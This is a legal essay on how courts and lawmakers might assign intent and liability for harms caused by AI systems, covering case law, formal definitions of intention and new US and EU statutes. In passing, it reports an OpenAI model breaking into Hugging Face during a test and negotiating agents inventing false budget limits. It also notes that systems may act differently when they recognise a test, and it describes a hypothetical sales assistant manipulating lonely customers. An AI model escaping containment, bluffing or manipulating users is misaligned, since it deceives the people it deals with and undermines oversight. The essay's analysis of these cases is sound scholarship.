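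Someone who builds a system in order to steal is easy to convict, because criminal law treats him like a man who sends an unwitting child to take a wallet. If nobody wanted the crime, a prosecutor can sometimes rely on recklessness and treat the decision to deploy the system or keep it running as the guilty act. She must prove that the person who made that decision was aware of a serious risk of the kind of harm that occurred, but not that he foresaw exactly what the system would do. Under the *Model Penal Code*, she must also prove that ignoring the risk was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

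A fatal crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to prove that a company had the required state of mind. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control, and had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

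A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness, and received three years' probation. Her distraction was easier to prove than Uber's state of mind. To convict Uber's managers, a prosecutor would have needed to show that particular people understood how dangerous the car had become, but knowledge of its separate weaknesses may have been spread across several teams.

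Proof of recklessness is also not enough when an offence requires a more culpable state of mind. After the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, a prosecutor using the main federal hacking statute would have had to prove intentional or knowing conduct, not just that OpenAI's staff had ignored a risk of escape.

A company can also commit a crime when it responds to an accident. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. A year later Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. People had written the report, so prosecutors did not need to know what the car's software had learned.

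### Why not punish the result?

Legislators could remove the need for a guilty mind, as they already have for some regulatory offences. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over a rat-infested food warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so, not that he was conscious of doing wrong.

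Many scholars oppose extending strict liability to serious crimes. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it is unfair to punish people who had no real opportunity to obey the law. A deployer who tested a system thoroughly and was still surprised by it is in that position. Strict liability could also strongly discourage deployment, since no further precaution would protect a careful deployer from conviction. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argued in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016) that an operator should be criminally liable only for failing to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

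The best reply is that a rich company may treat damages as a cost of doing business and take a conviction more seriously. But a conviction need not depend on either strict liability or one person's knowledge. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if a gross failure in the way it organised its activities caused a death, and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. The jury asks whether the company fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. That would be a better question about Uber's test programme than what any one engineer knew. However, the Act applies only to deaths, and a convicted company cannot go to prison.

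## Can a court assign an intention to what an AI system does?

Some scholars would keep intent tests, rather than drop them as Britain's corporate manslaughter law does, and supply the missing intention through what lawyers call ascribed intent. Under this approach, a court assigns an intention based on outward conduct, regardless of what anyone had in mind. The proposals for AI differ mainly in what evidence the court would use.

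### Presuming that a program intends what is foreseeable

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or drop the mental element. Under the second option, if the law requires a human defendant to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead consider whether the people who design, maintain and use the program acted reasonably. Where the law already sets a higher standard than reasonableness, as it does for fiduciaries such as trustees, that standard would still apply when a program does the work.

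The best argument against a pure intent rule is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with software. A brokerage whose trader places decoy orders faces serious legal consequences. If it gives the trader's job to a learning system and the decoys continue, a pure intent rule reduces its liability. A bill that two American senators introduced in December 2023 would have closed this gap for securities violations by removing the state-of-mind requirement, while excusing anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

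The presumption about foreseeable consequences covers results that are only possible, while the tort rule behind it covers only those that a person knows are substantially certain. A gap between men and women is foreseeable for almost any hiring model trained on past decisions. If courts presumed that every such gap was intended, employers would face claims of intentional discrimination, with punitive damages, even when the model accurately measured applicants' ability to do the job. This would erase the distinction in *Feeney* between acting "because of" an effect and "in spite of" it.

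The reasonableness rule is easier to defend, but it replaces the intent test. For copyright, for example, Ayres and Balkin would let AI companies claim fair use only if they took reasonable precautions, such as filters that block long copied passages, so a court would not have to ask what the program intended.

### Whose liberty is at stake?

Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect. They anticipate the objection that readers and listeners also have a right to receive ideas. They answer that an audience's wish to hear a defamatory claim doesn't protect a person who knowingly defames a politician, so listeners' rights don't justify a subjective test for programs either.

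That answer works less well for people who publish what a program writes. Suppose a local reporter uses a language model to summarise a thousand pages of council records and prints its false statement that the mayor took a bribe. If a human assistant had made the mistake, the mayor would have to prove actual malice. Ayres and Balkin say that ordinary defamation law should apply to human users, but they add a duty to take reasonable steps to check AI output. Read literally, that duty would let the mayor sue for negligence. The reporter has as much freedom to lose as she would with a human assistant, and the risk of such a suit may lead a small newspaper to stop reading the records.

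Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice whenever someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, true or not. That might catch a researcher who asks for every scandal involving a senator and then checks each one. The existing test can treat her case more carefully. If she knew that her tool often invented accusations and she published one unchecked, a jury could find that she had the real doubts that actual malice requires.

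If courts judged criminal defendants by reasonableness instead of purpose, they could imprison people for carelessness. A company that sells tenant scores, however, can't be imprisoned, and its scores contribute little to public debate. The liberty argument therefore supports objective standards mainly in civil claims against commercial deployers.

### Reading intent from behaviour

Gervais and Nay argue that Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far the law already departs from relying on inner mental states. Both pairs would ascribe intentions to AI systems, but Gervais and Nay would look closely at what the system did. Courts treat persistence as a sign of purpose in people. For example, someone who tries a stranger's front door, then the back door, then a window probably means to get in. If an AI system adapts to obstacles in the same way, they argue, a court may draw a similar inference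 to decide what its owner is responsible for.

Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave like this. In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system in a test environment designed to obstruct it with missing software, blocked files, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. The order and severity of these problems varied at random over 50 trials. The agents rarely just repeated a failed command, and none of them switched to a different goal, even when they gave up. They succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild, because small repairs were hopeless when all four occurred together and the agents started again with a new design, sometimes in another programming language.

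In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, while the seller's had to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither received a contract template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

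The server experiment is weak evidence about the hard cases, because its instructions stated the goal, whereas courts struggle with results that nobody asked for. A conventional program with a long list of fallbacks would also stick to its goal. The evidence of persistence is itself limited, since no change of goal in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 6 percent. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the tests cover only selected conditions, and they disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

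The negotiations are more revealing, because each false budget ceiling served a goal in a way nobody had specified. They are most useful as evidence of what a deployer could expect. A company that knows negotiating agents bluff, and deploys one without checking its claims, is aware of a risk, which can help to prove recklessness. If the company deliberately avoids testing for bluffing, Gervais and Nay would let a court infer that it knew what the test would have shown.

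Under one proposal, courts would weigh five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same behaviour might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

This flexibility has a drawback, because only independence and persistence reveal much about a system's aims. Opacity is a good reason to make a company explain itself, and use in a hospital is a good reason to demand extra care, but neither makes a mistake deliberate. A résumé filter that runs unsupervised and can't be explained might satisfy several factors, but none of them establishes whether it rejected women because they were women.

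Putting numbers on the factors doesn't solve this. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-started action, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. They want to use the average to decide how much oversight a system needs, and they say nobody has yet validated it. The average would be misleading as evidence of intent. A system that scored zero on foresight and full marks on everything else would average 3.2 and land in the second-highest of their five levels, yet a court should hesitate to say that a system intended a result it could not anticipate.

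### Reading intent from the design

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes judging the fault of an AI system's makers by three features of the system. Its goal-directedness stands in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight, and its safety design shows how much care the makers took.

Reward functions, training data and safety logs are attractive as evidence of intent because they leave records that claimants can demand in a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a reward for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe. A reward for maximising engagement "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence.

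A formula from the American judge Learned Hand can be used to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $20,000 filter would remove a 5 percent chance of a $1 million loss, leaving out the filter is unreasonable, because the expected loss is $50,000. The system's own risk scores might supply the probability.

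However, a reward function records what the developer rewarded, and the system may have learned something else, as the game program that ran past the coin did. Hilbert's layers of human intention have the same limit, because what people intended may also differ from what the system learned.

The substitute for foresight also favors claimants too much. If engineers read a log that showed a danger, the log is strong evidence of knowledge. But Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as warned of any risk described in their training data. Text from much of the internet covers nearly every known danger, so the developer of a language model trained on it would count as warned of almost everything. What a company should have known is in any case a question of negligence. Only goal-directedness is about intent, and it works best when someone wrote the harmful goal down.

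### A definition that can be tested

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it in a machine. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

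The same test works on a hiring decision. Suppose an AI agent must choose between two shortlists:

- Shortlist A passes 20 percent of the women who applied, and its candidates would stay for an average of 30 months.
- Shortlist B passes 25 percent of the women, and its candidates would stay for 27 months.

Two versions of the agent choose Shortlist A. One scores only the length of stay, in months. The other has also learned to mark down women, and subtracts 0.4 from that score for each percentage point of women passed.

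| | Score if the agent values only long stays | Score if it also marks down women |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist A | 30 | 22 |
| Shortlist B | 27 | 17 |
| B, if its candidates were sure to stay 30 months | 30 | 20 |
| B, if it were sure to pass only 20 percent of women | 27 | 19 |
| B, if both were guaranteed | 30 | 22 |

For the agent that values only long stays, guaranteeing the 30 months makes B as good as A, while guaranteeing fewer women makes no difference. That agent therefore intended the long stays but not the exclusion of women. For the agent that marks down women, B is as good as A only when both guarantees apply, so it intended both results.

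Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) show in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* why a definition of intention has to allow for combined reasons. In their example, a man plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. If either one were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intended neither.

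The two hiring agents reject exactly the same women, but one rejects them in spite of their sex and the other partly because of it. This is the distinction in *Feeney*, and a court can use the test to draw it without examining anyone's mind.

The definition also covers outcomes that are a means to an end. Suppose a trading system earns $2 with an honest order and $9 if it adds decoys that push the price down. If the price were certain to fall anyway, the honest order would earn $10 and the system would have no reason to add decoys, so under the definition it intended the fall. Even if the owner had no such intent, the program has something very like the specific intent that American law on price manipulation requires.

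A court would still have to choose which alternative to compare the agent's choice with. Suppose the agent that marks down women had been choosing between A and a third shortlist, which also passes 20 percent of women but whose candidates would stay only 25 months. Under the test, it would then have intended only the longer stays. Halpern accepts that the answer can depend on the comparison. In one of his examples, a man takes a job partly to impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the salary and to impress her, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. Opposing experts could therefore choose different comparisons and reach different answers from the same data.

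An investigator can't read a trained system's scores off a table like the one above, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. The investigator guarantees an outcome, and if the system then changes what it does, it had intended that outcome. They apply this test to versions of the coin game in which researchers placed the coin directly in front of the program. A program trained with the coin always at the end of the level still went to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end, which showed that it had intended to get the coin.

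They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. Asked whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its original answer to get an ambulance there.

Another trial exposed a weakness in the definition. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, but it more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. Changing a prompt often changes more than one thing, so an investigator would have to try many wordings.

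A system that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Still, the method relies on what the system does, which gives it a clear advantage over reading a model's written reasoning, an unreliable record of the model's aims.

The definition fits rules that require purpose, but it excludes side effects that the agent knew were certain, which tort law treats as intended. Halpern measures blame separately, by how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, and reduces the blame if the alternative was burdensome. A court could use the probabilities that the defendant should have known, as in Halpern's example of a doctor who never read a drug's warnings. That comes close to negligence, and the comparison with an alternative resembles the search for a less discriminatory model.

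In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes measuring intention by degree, with an "intention quotient" that investigators could calculate after an accident. This number could be useful evidence, but a judge would still have to decide how high it must be to establish intent.

### From the system's aim to the company's liability

Even if an expert proves that the hiring agent marked down women because they were women, the court must still connect that aim to a company. The obvious model is employer liability, which holds an employer responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took care to prevent them. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court applied this rule to crime and upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar company.

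Those managers had intentions of their own, which the court attributed to the railway. With an AI system, a court needs one legal fiction to give the system an intention and another to attribute that intention to the company. Together, these fictions could make a careful deployer liable for an intentional wrong that no person committed. This would impose strict liability on the company and add the stigma of a finding of intent.

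The fiction causes the least trouble in contract law. American statutes recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review, and Gervais and Nay argue that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. They add that a company that gives its agent a broad mandate should bear the risk of surprises. Mukherjee and Chang reply that a program can't legally be an agent, because agency requires both sides to consent and the principal to have control. Legislators or judges could extend the rule by analogy, but they would have to justify doing so.

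*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder asks AI agents to research a market, design a product and prepare an investor pitch without supervision. The pitch might contain misleadingly optimistic forecasts. If the founder never read them, fraud would be hard to prove because the founder didn't know they were false. An investor might have a better claim that sending out unread forecasts was negligent, which wouldn't require proof that the software intended to deceive.

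Animal law is a model for holding deployers liable without inventing intentions for AI systems. Gervais and Nay note that animals behave purposefully, but the law generally assigns the risk to their keepers instead of attributing intentions to the animals. An owner who knows that a dog is dangerous can be strictly liable when it bites. An equivalent rule for AI would make deployers liable for harmful tendencies they knew about. This rule suits learned behaviour, but it also needs a duty to test, because deployers could otherwise avoid liability by not looking for harmful tendencies.

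What counts as a company's knowledge is disputed. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The federal appeals court in Boston held that the jury could add together what different employees knew, because companies divide knowledge among their staff. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by making sure that no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

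The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to combine what separate employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a 2010 case about false claims for government money. It worried that a jury could piece together a guilty state of mind from innocent facts known to people who had never spoken to each other.

Suppose a firm's data scientist knows that its model marks down applicants who use the word "women's", but thinks the model is only a prototype. A recruiter knows that the firm uses the model to reject applicants, but not how it works. Their combined knowledge shows that the firm is rejecting people for using the word. That could satisfy a rule that requires knowledge, at least in a court that allows employees' knowledge to be pooled. It can't prove purpose, because neither employee wanted to exclude women.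 Pooling also wouldn't help Robby Starbuck against Google, since he must prove actual malice by the people responsible for the publication.

### Which company is the principal?

The models borrowed from employment law are built around one employer, while an AI system often has a developer and a separate deployer. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each controls, much as Hilbert does. Ayres and Balkin similarly compare the companies that train, adapt and offer a model to the firms in a product's supply chain, each with duties that depend on its role. This is a sensible way to divide a duty of care, but an intention is harder to divide because a company can supply part of a system without sharing the whole system's purpose.

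Suppose a manufacturer rents a negotiating agent and tells it to get the lowest price. The agent makes up a budget limit, a habit it learned when the developer trained it. The manufacturer gave the instruction and got the discount, but only the developer could have trained the agent not to do this.

English courts have faced a similar problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith*, decided in the 1940s, a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver injured someone. Although the hire contract described the driver as the firm's employee, the House of Lords held the authority liable because the firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning, the developer of a closed model would be responsible for how the model carries out its tasks. A deployer that retrained an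 open model would take over that responsibility.

Control may also be shared. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two companies liable for the same worker's negligence because both had been entitled to control his work. A court could likewise hold both a developer and a deployer liable when the developer's training and the deployer's instructions both contributed to the harm.

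To help separate the developer's contribution from the manufacturer's, an expert could run the agent many times with the developer's default instructions and then many times with the manufacturer's. If the agent invented budget ceilings equally often in both cases, the habit probably came with the product. If it did so only after the manufacturer told it to win at any cost, the manufacturer would bear more of the responsibility. The seller shouldn't have to wait for the result, because it dealt with the manufacturer, which could compensate the seller first and then claim a share from the developer.

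## Which standard have lawmakers chosen for AI since 2025?

Lawmakers can choose a standard for AI, whereas judges have to fit learned systems into rules written for people. Since 2025, lawmakers have made different choices. The US federal government has been withdrawing effects-based discrimination rules, and Texas has put an intent requirement into its AI statute. New Jersey and Illinois have added effects-based rules, and the European Union bans some manipulative systems even when nobody intended the manipulation.

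### Executive Order 14281

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on disparate impact, the effects-based test that began with *Griggs*. The order's stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). It relies on a strong version of the quota objection, that such liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing.

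Trump's executive order on disparate impact works mainly through enforcement, because a president can't repeal a statute and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, it also pushed them to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift court orders won on this theory. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability* notes that the executive order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules.

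Federal agencies then moved away from disparate impact. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to close all charges that rested only on disparate impact, though workers can still sue on their own. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the matter to the courts. That would remove detailed guidance but not end private housing claims, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

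Federal agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination that involves AI. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues cite two settlements. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 over a tool that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. In February 2026 the Justice Department settled with a company whose AI-generated job advertisements had excluded US workers. The exclusion was explicit in both cases, but investigators would find no such rule or advertisement if a model had learned a proxy for a protected trait.

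### The credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the most important change for AI lending. Under its rule, published on April 22, 2026, and in force since July 21, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB had never taken that position, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul*. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

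The bureau relies on the test from *Inclusive Communities*, the housing case, which is whether a statute's text refers to consequences. The employment statutes, for example, forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, while the credit statute only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant on a protected ground. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* quotes the bureau's conclusion that the credit statute lacks "effects-based language" of the kind found in other statutes. The bureau adds that the original regulation relied solely on the legislative history of the 1976 amendments.

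NCLC, a consumer law organisation, replies that the bureau is rejecting 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. NCLC's best evidence is probably that Congress amended the credit statute several times and never removed the effects test from the regulation. The Supreme Court gave weight to similar history in *Inclusive Communities*, but in that case Congress had also added exemptions that made little sense unless disparate impact claims existed. The Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows such claims, and in 2024 it told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The bureau's textual argument is respectable, but a court could reasonably reject it.

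In practice, the bureau has been stricter about evidence than an intent test requires. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. But American courts also accept circumstantial evidence of intent, as in *Arlington Heights*.

The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026). The rule also doesn't affect state law, so Massachusetts could bring another case like the one against Earnest, the student lender.

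Two lawsuits challenge the revised rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the plaintiffs in the first include two non-profits and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies sell statistical analysis and software to lenders that want to check their compliance, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs filed in Washington, D.C. on May 27, 2026, but the revised rule took effect anyway.

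The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations brought the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also object to two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restrict lending programmes designed to reduce racial and other disparities.

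### States that keep the effects test

Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on September 17, 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, welcomed the guidance on behalf of a fair housing organisation.

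New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop the rules, which its lawyers call "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that they force lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That argument, like the similar objection to disparate impact in hiring, is weaker if the lender can switch to an equally accurate model.

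Illinois has the clearest effects-based clause written for AI. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on protected grounds. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for those grounds. The clause requires no proof of intent, but it doesn't define how large a gap in outcomes between groups counts as discrimination, or mention a business justification. Courts will probably have to take the threshold and the justification from older cases.

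### Six laws side by side

Other new laws differ more in what they require. The table gives their status on December 5, 2026.

| Law | What it covers | State of mind required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas House Bill 149 | Building or using AI in order to discriminate unlawfully | Intent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Failing to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None | Repealed in May 2026 before taking effect |
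| Colorado SB 26-189 | Failing to give people notice, access to data or human review | None, though a knowing violator can lose the chance to fix the problem first | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation and exploitation that lead, or are likely to lead, to significant harm | None if the system has the prohibited effect | Applicable since February 2, 2025 |
| California AB 316 | The defence that an AI system acted autonomously | Whatever the underlying claim requires | In force since January 1, 2026 |
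| EU Product Liability Directive | Certain harm caused by defective products, including software | None | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

### Texas asks what the company wanted

The Texas act forbids anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent, but the attorney general can still use it alongside other evidence of purpose.

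An earlier Texas bill would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the final act dropped that requirement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reads the act as requiring both intent and an adverse outcome. The prohibition itself, though, mentions only a person's intent in developing or deploying the system, so a company that built a filter to exclude women might break the law before the filter rejected anyone.

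Other clauses also depend on intent. One covers systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. It probably would not cover a companion chatbot that learned to encourage suicide in the course of keeping a teenager talking, if its maker wanted only to keep users engaged. Another forbids developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. That is a stricter intent requirement than the motivating-factor rule in *Arlington Heights*, and a company that also had a commercial aim might escape liability.

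Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to correct a violation. The penalty for a violation that can't be corrected can reach $200,000. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and monitoring, which could expose a manager's plan to use a proxy. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing and has followed a recognised risk framework. This gives companies only a small incentive to look for violations, since a company that never looked is unlikely to have had the forbidden intent.

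Texas appears to have brought no public case under the discrimination clause. The act doesn't displace federal employment law, so a rejected applicant in Texas can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII.

### Colorado tries reasonable care, then disclosure

Colorado's 2024 act would have applied an objective standard of conduct to AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to prevent known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. A difference in impact alone would not have breached this duty. According to the summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), a developer who took specified steps would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

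Deployers also had to keep a risk management policy and assess a system's likely impact before using it. These duties would have given a court much of the evidence that disparate impact claims lack, and made it harder for an employer to say it had never checked for a gap.

The law never took effect. Industry criticism led the legislature to postpone it from February to June 2026, and a working group of companies, consumer advocates and public bodies negotiated a replacement. The AI company xAI challenged the original act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order, while Arnold & Porter calls it a stay not based on the merits. The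 act's repeal is therefore not evidence that reasonable care is unworkable or unconstitutional.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk policies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado hits reset* (2026). Existing discrimination laws will apply to automated decisions, so those laws will determine whether deployers are judged by effects or intent. Deployers must tell people before they use an automated system for an important decision. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for the personal data involved, correct mistakes and have a person reconsider the decision.

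These rights would help an applicant whose file lists the wrong employer. They would do much less for a woman whose file is accurate but whose score is low because the model penalises employment gaps. She would need other applicants' results to see the pattern, and the act doesn't entitle her to them. A human reviewer who sees only her file may also miss the pattern. Developers must describe a system's training data, risks and limitations, but they no longer have to document foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination specifically.

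The new act divides liability better. It allocates fault according to each company's share of responsibility and protects developers from claims over uses they didn't intend. It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of a system, so a large vendor can't use its standard contract to pass all the risk to a small employer.

The attorney general alone will enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a problem, but a knowing or repeat violator may not. Colorado uses knowledge to decide how harshly to treat a violation, much as American copyright law uses wilfulness. Neither act has been enforced. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

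### What the FTC objected to

Colorado's retreat did not satisfy the FTC, which in July 2026 proposed a policy statement under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency objected to the new act's liability clause because a developer could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use its system. The FTC believes this might lead the developer to alter the system's outputs without telling users, who expect the most accurate answers available. The agency considers such undisclosed changes deceptive and argues that federal law probably overrides a state law that requires them.

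Under the FTC's own standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, whatever the company's motive. A developer that adjusted a model in good faith to comply with Colorado law could therefore violate Section 5. The administration wants proof of intent before it holds a lender liable for a racial gap, but not before it holds an AI company liable for misleading users. The two positions can be reconciled, since deception and discrimination are different wrongs, but the administration clearly doesn't object in principle to liability without intent.

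The objection has several weaknesses. Reducing a disparity doesn't always make a model worse at its job, as the retraining of the health algorithm showed. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other signatories also argue that no model is neutral to begin with, because developers choose its data and shape its outputs, and that most customers expect a product to comply with the law.

The FTC's own solution also weakens its claim that the laws conflict. It lets a developer adjust its outputs if it tells users clearly and prominently, so a developer can usually obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing the adjustments. The FTC would have a better case against a state law that required adjustments and forbade disclosing them, but Colorado's act does not do that.

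The FTC concedes that the FTC Act contains no express clause overriding state law. The state attorneys general say only Congress or the courts can decide whether the Act does so. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August. Even in a final statement, the agency would mainly be telling companies whom it intends to pursue.

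### "The objective, or the effect" in Europe

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including the use of subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that choice causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, on systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, uses the same "objective, or the effect" wording.

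The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was closer to an intent standard because it covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Under the final wording, a regulator can show either that the system was meant to distort behaviour or that it did so.

The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, treat the ban as covering systems that manipulate people even if no human planned it, although the word "purposefully" could be read as requiring intent. A system might, for example, learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from the people who judge its answers. The act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm.

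Suppose a shop trains an AI sales assistant to maximise revenue. The assistant learns, without the shop asking for it, to tell lonely customers that it will be hurt if they leave, and some of them run up serious debts. The attorney general would have no claim under the Texas act because nobody intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Article 5 could apply if an investigator showed that the messages changed what customers bought, perhaps by comparing them with customers who used a plainer version of the assistant.

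This test is still hard to meet, because ordinary persuasion is lawful and a regulator has to connect the technique to both a distorted decision and significant harm. The preamble makes some allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that a company could not foresee or control. This adds a small element of the reasonable care standard, but the article has no general defence for a company that tested its system carefully.

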